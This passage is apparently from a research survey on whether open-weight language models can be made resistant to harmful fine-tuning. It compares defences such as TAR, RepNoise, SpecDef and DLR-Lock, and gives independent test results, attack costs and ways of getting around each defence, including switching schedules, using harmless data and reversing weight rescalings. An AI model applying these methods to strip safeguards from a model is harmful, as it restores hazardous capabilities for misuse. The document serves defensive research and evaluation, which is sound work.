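### Another trainer, schedule or dataset

Qi and colleagues then replaced the original training programs with a widely used standard one, keeping the same settings. Attacks became more consistent against both defences, and RepNoise no longer gave any visible protection. A fault in the RepNoise code may partly explain the change. The code also trained the attacker's model to predict the blank filler at the end of each example, which would have made the attacks in the original tests weaker than real attacks using ordinary software.

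TAR was also sensitive to the schedule, which sets how the step size changes during training. A new schedule turned an attack that sometimes failed into one that consistently recovered most of the hazardous knowledge. The testers traced the difference to the first few steps. Under the old schedules, the gradients in those steps were extremely large and the attacker's loss rose sharply, probably because the updates damaged the model. Under the new schedule, the loss fell smoothly to near zero.

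High curvature could produce this pattern. In the one-weight model, each step multiplies the distance to the harmful optimum by $1-\eta h$. With $\eta h=3$, the distance doubles at every step and the attack fails. With a step size ten times smaller, the factor is 0.7 and the attack succeeds. A developer who tested only the larger step size would see apparently perfect resistance.

The most surprising results came from changing the data. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples largely restored RepNoise's willingness to answer harmful questions. TAR recovered most of its hazardous knowledge from fine-tuning on text that its developers had meant the model to keep. Harmless text can't teach a model about bioweapons, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. (For TAR, this depends on the text really being harmless, and its developers had once had to remove many biology-related examples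 from the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities.)

These findings matter for the bilevel program because the defender doesn't know what data the attacker will use. TAR trains against a short list of simulated attackers, and RepNoise doesn't simulate any. An attacker who trains on other data may follow a path through weight space that neither objective covers. PATCHER, the defence with the longer simulated attack, also lost most of its advantage when the harmful examples came from a different dataset.

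### What the defended model had already lost

The term $R(x)$ for lost usefulness was much larger than the original TAR tests suggested. The table compares the ordinary Llama 3 8B model with the corrected TAR version, before any attack. Scores are percentages, using whichever of two prompt formats worked better for the model on each test.

| Test | Ordinary model | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
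| School maths (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (Sorry-Bench) | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

Tamirisa and colleagues measured usefulness mainly with MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs only one letter per answer. The defended model did much worse when it had to write out a solution. It also often answered ordinary biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with nonsense.

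The defence covered only hazardous biology, but it made the model more willing to answer other harmful requests, even when nobody had tampered with it. A developer who released this version would have had a worse model, with protection that a standard training program could remove.

### Training for longer

Suppose that a defence works as intended against the attack its developer had in mind. The attacker can still keep training. Zloczower and colleagues studied this case, and began by asking what the objectives of fifteen defences actually protect. They found four templates, each of which adds something to ordinary safety training. With $\ell(x)$ for the loss in that training, the templates look roughly like this:

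| Template | Objective | What it protects | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | $\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(x+\delta)$ | Weights or activations within a set distance of the release | 6 |
| Information removal | $\ell(x)-\beta L_h(x)+\alpha N(x)$ | The harmful representations that exist during training | 2 |
| Look-ahead | $\ell(x)+\lambda\,T(A(x))$ | The model after a simulated attack $A$ | 6 |
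| Coupling | $\ell(x)+C(x)$ | A link between harmful and harmless behaviour | 2 |

Here $L_h$ is the loss on harmful answers, $N$ penalizes useful structure in the activations on harmful text, $T$ scores the attacked model, and $C$ ties harmful progress to a loss of general ability. One defence combines two templates and is counted under both, so the counts add up to sixteen. TAR, MLAC, Booster and CTRAP are look-ahead defences, RepNoise removes information, and SEAM uses coupling.

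Every template limits the attacker it models, through either the size of $\Delta$ or the length of $A$. Zloczower and colleagues argue, plausibly but without proof, that enough training will carry the weights beyond whatever the template covers. A defence can still work outside the region it was trained on, as TAR did when it resisted some 500-step attacks after simulating only 64 steps. The templates don't specify how far such resistance extends, so the researchers measured it.

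Six defences were built on each of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Hugging Face's Zephyr. Booster and CTRAP simulate an attacker's optimization steps during training. Vaccine, VAA and a method based on sharpness-aware unlearning aim for a robust basin, a region where small changes to the weights do little to weaken the defence. SDD is a coupling defence that teaches the model to answer harmful questions with fluent but irrelevant text, so that unlearning this habit should also damage its ability to follow instructions.

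The researchers attacked every model in the same way, training it on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes (3,375 steps). They repeated the attack at three peak step sizes, for a total of 72 runs on defended models. At 21 points in each run, the researchers measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions and harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automated judge that scores answers from 0 (useless for the harmful purpose) to 1.

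All 72 models ended more harmful than they were at release, by an average of 0.372, with individual rises from 0.022 to 0.520. Because a model that starts near zero has little room to become less harmful, comparisons with undefended models are more informative. On Llama 3.1 at the largest step size, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528. In most of the 72 runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so the defences often delayed the rise only slightly.

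The results were not equally bad everywhere, though. The table shows four runs at the largest step size.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness after the attack | General ability before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 | 0.393 | 0.451, 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574, 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.241 (peak 0.363) | 0.455, 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425, 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine made the model both more harmful and more capable, which is the worst outcome for the defender. CTRAP was meant to make the model's general ability collapse, but the attacked model lost only about an eighth of it. VAA on Qwen3 did better, since the attack left a moderately harmful model that scored about as well as guessing.

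VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception. It kept harmfulness low at all three step sizes throughout the attack. But the defence lowered Zephyr's general ability score by more than a third, from 0.664, before any attack. An attack longer than 3,375 steps might also have succeeded.

The researchers didn't adapt the attack to any of the defences. A motivated attacker could have used the same settings or looked for better ones, so the measured harmfulness is a lower bound on what they could achieve against these models.

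### Letting the attacker choose

To find a best response, an attacker must search for good settings. Hossain and colleagues included this search in TamperBench, which covers nine kinds of tampering: two fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one disturbs its internal signals while it runs. For each model and each kind of tampering, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result within the benchmark's 10 percent limit on lost capability. That result is much closer to the minimum over a family of protocols than the result of any single attack, although 40 trials can still miss the strongest attack.

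In TamperBench's tests of 21 models, the most harmful attack on 14 of them was a version of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with the kind of prompts people use to trick models. Its average score was 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning scored almost as high, at 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 when it trained a small add-on. An attacker therefore gains little from the more elaborate method, and a defence that blocked only jailbreak-tuning would barely help.

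Ordinary post-training can also affect tamper resistance, but not in a consistent direction. After attacks, Qwen3 chat models were somewhat less harmful than their base models. Llama 3 chat models were more harmful than theirs, apparently because they gave better answers to harmful questions, not because they refused less often. The differences were mostly modest.

The defences largely failed. Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama 3 8B that their original developers had published. TAR lowered worst-case harmfulness by 0.12, but the model it produced scored only 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Another defence, CRL, reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but did not change the average after malicious attacks. CRL might therefore prevent some accidents even though it doesn't stop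 attackers.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves, using the settings from the original papers, and applied each to three models. After malicious attacks, four of the defences, including Booster and SDD, left both chat models with an average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended average. Two others reduced the Llama models' general score to less than 0.1, but those models still had an average harmfulness of at least 0.70 after the same attacks.

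Poor settings could explain some of these failures, so the researchers tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2 percent harmful data. Then, as in the Stackelberg game, they let the attacker search again. Against the weak attack, tuning reduced harmfulness with Booster from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama 3 base model. Against a full-strength attack, harmfulness ended at 0.82 or higher for every version of both defences.

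Trained defences can work against attackers similar to the ones they were built for, which helps a company that runs the fine-tuning itself more than a developer who publishes the weights.

### Scoring the whole attack

Most tests compare a model before and after an attack, which misses how long the defence held. A model that resists for 400 steps is harder to misuse than one that fails after 50, even if both end up equally harmful. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore measured models every 100 steps during 500-step attacks and combined the results into a single number, the tamper resistance integral. With time scaled so that the attack runs from 0 to 1, it is

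$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^1 S(t)\,C(t)\,dt.$$

$S(t)$ is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong at time $t$, and $C(t)$ is its average accuracy on three general tests. The score multiplies them at each moment, so a model does well only if it is safe and capable at the same time.

Among eleven models, Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini came first with 0.358, although it had no special defence. Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal signals during safety training, scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. The 0.005 difference between the two Llama models is too small to mean much, since halving the number of examples per step changed the undefended model's score by 0.022 and each test had only 100 questions. TAR came last, with 0.145.

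TAR's score shows a problem with the measure. Its average $S$ was 0.917, so it answered only about 8 percent of the hazardous questions correctly, while guessing among four options would give 25 percent. The model probably often failed to give a valid answer, as its general accuracy of about 14 percent also suggests. A model that guessed every answer would score about $0.75\times0.25\approx0.19$, which is higher than TAR's score.

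The product can also rank defences in the wrong order. Suppose an attack restores all of one model's hazardous knowledge, so that the model answers 70 percent of both kinds of question correctly. The product is then $0.3\times0.7=0.21$. A second model collapses under attack and can only guess, for a product of 0.19. The first model scores higher even though its attacker gets everything they wanted and the second model's attacker gets nothing. In the game, the defender's loss includes the model's usefulness before an attack, while ability after the attack belongs in the attacker's payoff, so a better score would report the two separately.

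Measuring throughout the attack is still a good idea. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that safety and capability sometimes fell and then partly recovered, so a test that stops at an arbitrary step can overstate or understate the attack's effect.

### What a delay costs the attacker

A defence that only slows attackers down may still be worth having if the delay makes misuse expensive. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of safes, where one common rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes. That is useful because a burglar can't stay in the building for long. Someone who has downloaded a model can work on it for as long as they like, so the delay helps mainly by making the attack more expensive.

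This cost is currently very low. Qi and colleagues estimate that their 1,000-step attacks on TAR took around $9\times10^{17}$ arithmetic operations with the most effective schedule, about the same as with the schedule that sometimes failed. A processor that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second and rents for $3 an hour would finish in less than 40 minutes, for about $2. The estimate leaves out some operations, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, the attack would cost about $20. Trying 40 combinations of settings at $2 each would cost $80.

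At $2 per thousand steps, a defence would have to force an attacker to train for 500,000 steps to deter one willing to spend $1,000. For a model with 70 billion weights, each step costs about nine times as much, so nearly 60,000 steps would be enough. Casper and colleagues report that papers on defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but independent tests support only several hundred steps. They add that the longest-lasting defences tend to do major damage to the model's knowledge and fluency.

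Besides computing power, an attacker needs suitable data and the skill to notice why an attack failed. These obstacles could stop many casual users, but nobody has measured them well. The results with harmless data make it doubtful that a shortage of harmful data would stop an attacker, at least where the knowledge is still in the weights. The attacks on RepNoise with 100 harmless examples took less than half as much computation as the attack with 10,000 harmful ones.

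### Small models and rough measures

The defended models in these fine-tuning tests all had about 8 billion weights or fewer, which is small by current standards. Hossain and colleagues also attacked two larger undefended models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, and found them about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones, so size alone is unlikely to provide protection. This result doesn't show whether a defence would work better or worse on a large model, which may have more room to separate harmful knowledge from the rest but may also offer more ways to recover it.

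The measures of harm are rough too. A multiple-choice biology test doesn't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and a high StrongREJECT score means only that an automated judge found the answers specific and convincing. Across the TamperBench attacks, rises in this score correlated with rises on three other tests of harmful behaviour, with coefficients between 0.54 and 0.71. The score is therefore good enough to show that safeguards have weakened, but not how dangerous the resulting model is. Small models may also give confident answers that don't work in practice, so a stronger model with the same score could be much more dangerous.

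The testers may have caused some of the failures. Zloczower and colleagues adapted the unlearning method from removing biology knowledge to training refusals, a task its developers had not designed it for. They also ran each attack with only one random seed and one dataset. Hossain and colleagues mostly used default settings for the defences they built, and tuning clearly helped against weak attacks. But poor reproduction can't explain the results for TAR and RepNoise, since testers broke the models that the developers had published.

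The tests also leave out several defences, including MLAC, SEAM and PATCHER, which may do better than the ones that failed. But some tampering involves no training, so it falls outside the attacks that these defences simulate. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning remain brittle against this kind of tampering.

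## Can a defence provably slow down every fine-tuning attack?

High curvature forces an attacker to take small steps. In a direction with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta h$, so training diverges if the step size $\eta$ is above $2/h$. Since all the weights normally share one step size, the direction with the highest curvature limits the step size in every direction.

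A developer might be able to slow down an attack just by adding some steep directions to the loss. Suppose an attacker has to move in two directions, one with curvature 1 and one with curvature 10,000. The steep direction limits the step size to less than 0.0002. At 0.0001, a single step reaches the minimum in the steep direction, but each step closes only a ten-thousandth of the remaining gap in the flat one. Cutting the flat direction's part of the loss to a hundredth of its starting value takes about 23,000 steps. If both curvatures were 1, one step would be enough.

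*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, which Rosati, Zeng and colleagues posted online in February 2026, presents a defence that works this way and a theorem about how little effort an informed attacker needs to get around it.

### Two bounds on the number of steps

The smoothness constant $L$ is the smallest number such that the gradient never changes by more than $L$ times the distance the weights move. It is at least as large as the curvature in any direction at any point. Let $\ell$ be the attacker's loss, $x_0$ the released weights and $x_*$ the weights where the attack ends up. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues use two standard results. For plain gradient descent on a smooth loss, convex or not, the number of steps $k$ needed to find a point where the gradient has norm at most $\epsilon$ is

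$$k \ge \frac{L^2\,\|x_0-x_*\|^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

For a convex loss and Yurii Nesterov's accelerated method, a form of gradient descent with momentum, the number needed to bring the loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum is

$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|x_0-x_*\|^2}{\epsilon}}-1.$$

If $L$ grows a millionfold, the first number grows a trillionfold and the second about a thousandfold.

Despite the $\ge$ signs, neither formula is a lower bound on the time an attack takes. With step size $1/L$, every step lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla\ell\|^2/(2L)$. The loss can't fall by more than $\ell(x_0)-\ell(x_*)$ in total if $x_*$ is a minimum, so the smallest gradient in the first $k$ steps satisfies

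$$\|\nabla\ell\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2L\,[\ell(x_0)-\ell(x_*)]}{k} \;\le\; \frac{L^2\,\|x_0-x_*\|^2}{k}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\epsilon^2$ gives the first formula. The optimizer is certain to have succeeded after that many steps, but it may succeed much sooner. For example, gradient descent with step size $1/L$ minimizes the loss $\frac12 Lx^2$ in one step for any $L > 0$. The middle expression also implies a weaker slowdown than the one on the right. If a defence changes neither the starting loss nor the lowest loss the model can reach, the number of steps that suffices grows in proportion to $L$, not $L^2$.

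Optimization theory has a lower bound close to the second formula. Up to a constant factor, no method that uses only gradients can give a better guarantee for all convex functions with the same $L$. But this shows only that each such method is slow on some function, which may not be the attacker's loss.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues state in their October 2026 paper that a guarantee for the optimizer and a resistance certificate need different arguments. The guarantee shows that each step makes at least some progress, while the certificate has to show that no allowed attack can make more than a certain amount of progress anywhere along its path. The two-direction example meets the standard for a certificate under plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, because its loss is quadratic. In a neural network the curvature varies from place to place, and an attacker who takes too large a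 step may land in a flatter region. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect that high curvature slows training, but experiments are needed to show whether it does so in a language model.

### Why curvature and not distance

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues consider three ways to slow an attack. A defender could look for a bad local minimum, where the harmful loss is still high but every small step makes it higher. The defender could also move the released weights farther from the harmful ones, or raise the curvature.

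Trapping the attacker in a bad minimum looks unpromising because models of deep networks from random matrix theory suggest that such minima are rare. Finding one can also be computationally intractable, and an attacker can escape it by adding noise to the training. Moving the weights farther from those the attacker wants fails because pretrained weights tend to be close to good weights for almost any new task, and methods that tried to increase the distance have not worked. A defence can raise curvature without changing the model's outputs, so the need to keep the model useful does not obviously limit how high the curvature can go.

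These are reasons for pessimism about the first two options, but they don't prove that either fails, because the results on bad minima are about simplified networks and the intractability result is for the worst case. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also reject flattening the loss, because it lets the attacker take larger steps, and making the gradients noisy, because it resembles a defence for image classifiers that other researchers had easily defeated.

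### How a weight matrix controls curvature

For a model with eight billion weights, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has eight billion rows and columns, which makes it too large to compute in full. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove a lower bound on its largest singular value that depends on individual weight matrices rather than the full Hessian. A matrix's largest singular value, written $\sigma_1$, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

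A network with three weights in a row shows where the bound comes from. Its output for an input $z$ is $w_3w_2w_1z$, and the second derivative with respect to $w_3$ and $w_1$ is $w_2z$. A large weight in the middle therefore makes the other two interact strongly. In a real network, the block of the Hessian for a pair of layers can have the form $ABC$, where $B$ is a weight matrix and $A$ and $C$ depend on the data and the rest of the network. The whole Hessian is at least as steep as any of its blocks, which gives

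$$\sigma_1(\text{Hessian}) \;\ge\; \rho_1\,\rho_2\,s_A\,s_C\;\sigma_1(B),$$

where $s_A$ and $s_C$ are singular values of $A$ and $C$, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are numbers between 0 and 1.

The factors $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ measure how well the directions that $B$ stretches most line up with the directions that $A$ and $C$ respond to. If they don't line up at all, the right-hand side is zero, so the bound guarantees nothing. The defender can reduce this risk by changing several layers and several singular values in each.

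### SpecDef

The defence, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), raises the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor $\alpha$ and adds extra layers that cancel the effect on the output. With a single weight, this is like replacing a weight of 1 with two weights in a row, 10,000 and 0.0001. Their product is still 1, so the model behaves as before, but adding 0.0001 to the second weight now doubles the output. An attacker has to use tiny steps to avoid overshooting in this direction, and with steps that small the rest of the model hardly learns.

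The defence mainly aims to make training fail altogether. Many language models stop learning when the step size is below about $10^{-6}$, because the updates become numerically ineffective. If the curvature is so high that training diverges at any step size above this floor, the attacker has no workable step size. The floor is an observation about common training setups, so the developer has to find a large enough $\alpha$ by trial.

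SpecDef needs no simulated attacks, and applying it to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds.

### Ten earlier defences at five step sizes

In the main test, the attackers fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to recover hazardous biology knowledge. Each run continued until the model scored above 60 percent on a multiple-choice test or diverged, meaning its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) had doubled. The comparison covered ten earlier defences. The table gives the average number of steps for some of them at four of the five step sizes.

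| Defence | $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RepNoise | not within 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | not within 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| SpecDef, $\alpha=10{,}000$ | diverged by 10 | diverged by 10 | diverged by 10 | diverged by 10 |

TAR looked excellent at the smallest step size, where its model still scored only 31 percent after 510 steps. At ten times that step size, it lasted about 66 steps, three times as long as the undefended model but still a very short time. All ten earlier defences eventually failed as the step size varied. At the largest step size, the longest-lasting was a model whose developers had filtered hazardous text out of its training data, and it lasted 126 steps.

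SpecDef behaved differently. All three runs at every step size diverged almost immediately, and the attacked models scored below 20 percent, worse than guessing. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues count this as a success, since the attacker ends up with a broken model. (They had applied SpecDef to a model that already had ELM, a method for erasing knowledge, because SpecDef doesn't remove any knowledge itself.)

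### A small multiplier can help the attacker

The choice of $\alpha$ was critical. The next table shows attacks at the smallest step size, with their average number of steps and average final score. In the second row, the attackers trained the model to comply with harmful requests.

| Attack | No SpecDef | $\alpha=1{,}000$ | $\alpha=10{,}000$ | $\alpha=1$ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge | 120 steps, 62% | 176 steps, 42% | 13 steps, 20% | 10 steps, 22% |
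| Harmful requests | 293 steps, 62% | 33 steps, 67% | 13 steps, 62% | 10 steps, 4% |

A multiplier of 10,000 made every run diverge for biology knowledge, but not for harmful requests, where the attacker reached a high score in a small fraction of the usual time. An attack on gpt-oss-20b also got faster, dropping from 580 steps to 16 with $\alpha=1{,}000$. In each case perplexity had doubled in at least one run, so some of these fast attacks probably damaged the model.

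As long as the steps stay stable, the steep directions speed up the attack by multiplying the effect of each update. As in the game with a jump, a weak defence can be worse than none, and the developer has to go well past the threshold. But the threshold differs between attacks, and the developer has to find it without knowing which attack will come.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also tried three optimizers that adapt to curvature. Sophia failed to recover the biology knowledge at $\alpha=1{,}000$, and AdaHessian failed at $\alpha=10{,}000$. Muon was the most successful, failing in every run only at $\alpha=100{,}000$. At its largest step size, with $\alpha=1{,}000$, it recovered the knowledge in 140 steps, compared with 316 steps for the model without SpecDef. These optimizers removed earlier defences very easily.

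In theory, an optimizer that accounted for curvature exactly wouldn't be affected by a simple rescaling of the weights. SpecDef's success against all three optimizers therefore depends partly on the approximations they make, and SpecDef might need a larger $\alpha$ against an optimizer with a better approximation. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues list attacks insensitive to reparameterization among the open questions.

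### What happens to usefulness

SpecDef barely affects the model's performance before an attack. Even with $\alpha$ set to a billion, scores on general knowledge, reasoning and common sense moved by at most one point in either direction, far less than with TAR.

SpecDef raises the curvature for every dataset, so it blocks harmless fine-tuning as effectively as harmful fine-tuning. This prevents users from weakening the safeguards by accident, but it most reliably stops those who use ordinary software and have no wish to look for a way around it. A developer who is happy to rule out fine-tuning might still find that acceptable, because anyone can still inspect the weights and run the model.

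### The cost of getting around it

The security result of Rosati, Zeng and colleagues is an upper bound on the resources an informed attacker needs. Let $M$ be the largest singular value among the defended model's weight matrices. An attacker who trains a model about $k$ times as large can reduce this value to $M^{1/k}$.

If training works again once the value is down to 100, then $M=10^6$ requires $k=3$ and $M=10^{12}$ requires $k=6$. Squaring the multiplier $M$ therefore only doubles the $k$ that the attacker needs.

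The result assumes that the network consists of weight matrices with activation functions between them, that these functions and their first two derivatives do not magnify their inputs by much, and that the input data is bounded. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues extend the argument to the other standard parts of a language model under similar conditions. The result also assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and has the resources for the larger model.

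In a test on a model with 360 million weights and SpecDef on all its layers, restoring trainability required about four times as many weights for $\alpha=100{,}000$, six times for 1 million and ten times for 10 million. SpecDef itself had already more than doubled the model's size. Memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The memory could be an obstacle for an attacker with a single small graphics card, especially with a larger model. For most others, the slower steps aren't much of a deterrent when an attack needs only a few dozen of them.

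A developer also can't guarantee that an attack will take even this much effort. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues think an easier attack is unlikely, but they don't prove it, and they acknowledge that SpecDef isn't designed to hide its changes. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, they argue that the known ways to change a network's weights without changing its outputs are simple enough for an informed attacker to detect and reverse with negligible effort.

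### Which defences does the theorem cover?

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the limit applies to any method that works by making harmful training converge slowly. Their proof is somewhat narrower. Under their assumptions, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without limit while keeping the outputs the same. If the data is bounded and the rest of the network does not magnify anything by much, only large weight matrices can make the curvature large. The second theorem then bounds the effort needed to reduce those large values.

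Extending this result to every defence that slows convergence also requires accepting that defences cannot work through bad minima or distance, and the argument for that is informal. The first theorem also does not cover a defence that raises curvature by a limited amount through some other part of the network, although a limited increase might provide little protection.

Some defences don't work by slowing convergence. With a self-destruction defence such as SEAM, harmful training can converge quickly and still leave the attacker with a useless model. If the released model lacks some dangerous knowledge, the attacker has to supply it, whatever the curvature. TAR is a mixed case. It changes the model's outputs and doesn't aim for high curvature, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it, and the evidence against it comes from tests.

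A defender can also make each step take more compute without increasing the number of steps, or prevent the attacker from changing the weights at all. The abstract of the February paper ends with a call for such broader methods, "not equivalent to controlling convergence rate".

### Slowing only harmful training

SpecDef's most obvious flaw is that it also blocks harmless training. In the February paper, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggested that future work could tie particular singular values to particular kinds of data. Domenic Rosati, Ali Dadsetan and colleagues pursued this idea in a July 2026 follow-up, *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues describe both papers as studies of curvature changes that preserve a model's outputs, with convergence guarantees that hold under specified assumptions about the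 attack.

A defence can selectively slow harmful fine-tuning because the curvature of the loss depends on the training data. Suppose harmful text activates two features in a model, A and B, while harmless text activates only B. If the developer raises the curvature along A alone, anyone training on harmful text has to take tiny steps, which slows their progress along B as well. Someone training on harmless text can still take normal steps because that text doesn't activate A.

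This approach is weak because an attacker may also find data that doesn't activate A. A finite-sample guarantee normally means that an estimate from a limited set of examples also holds, with high probability, for new examples from the same source. It would therefore cover an attacker with new data of the kind the developer had in mind, but not one with a different kind of data. Independent tests of TAR and RepNoise found that training on even harmless text could restore much of what those defences had suppressed. A defence that spares harmless training has to allow training on such text, so it makes sense only if the dangerous capability isn't already in the weights.

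*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a different selective defence that runs into the same difficulty. It blocks the gradients from harmful examples and lets safe examples train the model as usual. The defence can withstand harmful training if it blocks every harmful example, but it fails once some get through. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to damage it less. While Qwen3-14B trained on harmless data, the block consistently let through 100 percent of safe examples in two of three tests and at least 98 percent in the third. In the hardest test, with Llama 3.1 8B, it always let through more than 75 percent.

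### Making every step expensive

Sakamoto and colleagues, most of them at Apple, propose a lock that acts on the cost of a training step. They first define what a lock should achieve. Let $C(f\to p)$ be the lowest cost, in hours of processor time, of bringing the original model $f$ to performance $p$ on some new task, and let $C(g\to p)$ be the same for the locked model $g$. A lock with factor $\kappa>1$ has to satisfy

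$$C(g\to p)\;\ge\;\kappa\,C(f\to p)$$

for every task and every level of performance, while keeping the model almost as good as before. The minimum runs over all strategies the attacker could carry out, and includes the cost of searching for good settings. This is close to recovery time over a family of protocols, but in a unit that attackers actually pay for.

The definition assumes that the attacker knows exactly how the lock works but lacks the resources to pretrain or distill a comparable model. It also compares single attacks, so it leaves out the effort saved when one person unlocks the model and shares the copy.

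Sakamoto and colleagues tested whether a developer could train a model to be hard to train further. Using a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, they rewarded either high curvature or distance from the original weights, and penalized any change in the outputs. They tried 29 settings of the trade-off and three learning rates. No run greatly increased either quantity while leaving the outputs unchanged, although weights that achieve this exist and are easy to write down. The experiment is tiny, but the optimizer's failure to find such weights is a concern for any defence that depends on training to find resistant ones.

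Their own method, DLR-Lock, relies on the fact that training a network normally takes more memory than running it. To run a model, a computer can discard each layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them, but to compute gradients, it normally has to keep them all. DLR-Lock replaces each of the model's wide, shallow feed-forward blocks with a narrow, very deep network that imitates it and has about the same number of weights. A block with 150 million weights and a width of 4,096 would become a stack of about 280 layers if each layer had a bottleneck of 64. Running the model takes about the same resources as before, at least with specially written software, but training it takes much more memory.

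Sakamoto and colleagues prove that the locking factor is at least proportional to $d/r$, where $d$ is the width and $r$ the bottleneck. In this example $d/r$ is 64, but the constant of proportionality is unknown. The proof covers only an attacker who fine-tunes in the most straightforward way and keeps every intermediate result in memory, so the certificate is attack-relative in the sense of the first section. The proof also assumes that the locked model needs as much training data as the original and that training speed is proportional to the number of examples that fit in memory at once.

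The evidence that DLR-Lock withstands stronger attackers is experimental. The researchers tried training only some of the weights, training a small add-on, and turning the deep networks back into ordinary blocks. None of these brought the resources needed for adaptation back down. But the researchers were testing their own defence, and given the history of TAR and RepNoise, it seems wise to wait for independent tests. Like SpecDef, DLR-Lock also increases the resources needed for harmless fine-tuning. Sakamoto and colleagues present this partly as an advantage, since an attacker can't avoid the increase by choosing different data.

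### Keys and hardware

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues name three security technologies that might provide real guarantees, but do not analyse them. With hardware attestation, a chip proves which software it is running, so the weights are usable only inside approved programs. Functional encryption lets someone compute a particular result from encrypted data without seeing the data. Model compilation would turn the weights into a form that runs but is hard to modify.

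Researchers have tried simpler locks for years, mostly to protect companies' intellectual property. A table in *Structured access* (2022) lists several, including MimosaNet (2019), which made a network extremely sensitive to any change in its weights. In *Deep-Lock*, Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2020) encrypted every weight with keys derived from a master key, so that the model worked properly only for someone who had the master key. They reported that fine-tuning the encrypted weights didn't get around the lock. *Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (2023) uses a key that a chip generates from its own physical properties.

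These schemes keep out people who don't have the key. But an open-weight release is for everyone, so everyone needs the key. Once an attacker decrypts the weights on a computer they control, the weights are ordinary again. Tying the key to a chip helps only if the chip never reveals the decrypted weights, and then users can no longer inspect the model or run it on any machine they like.

According to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), earlier locking schemes treat the locked weights as fixed, so the lock degrades when a legitimate user fine-tunes the model. The paper's method lets people with the key fine-tune normally, while accuracy for everyone else falls to almost random, but the paper leaves large language models to future work.

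A lock that actually hid the weights would let the defender keep a secret from the attacker, which an open release does not, but it still wouldn't stop distillation.

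## Does removing the harmful knowledge before release give a guarantee?

A developer can try to avoid teaching a model dangerous knowledge rather than suppress it afterwards. Most of the attacks on trained defences recover knowledge that the released weights still contain. If the weights don't contain it, the attacker has to supply it, whatever optimizer, step size or data order they choose. The developer also doesn't need to predict which attack an adversary will use.

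### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One model was trained on all the data, and the others on a version without text on certain biology topics. These topics were a harmless stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

The filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model compiled from about 15,000 papers on the unwanted topics. A simple search flags every document that contains at least two of the terms, and a small classifier then decides which flagged documents to remove. The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.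 The word list caught 98 percent of the unwanted documents in a labelled test set, so some unwanted text probably got through.

Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. The strongly filtered model scored 43.2 percent on a broad knowledge test, compared with 44.9 percent for the unfiltered one. On four-option questions about the unwanted topics, the filtered model scored 35 percent and the unfiltered one 43 percent. When the models rated each answer without being given the other options, the filtered model scored 24 percent, no better than guessing, and the unfiltered one scored 36 percent.

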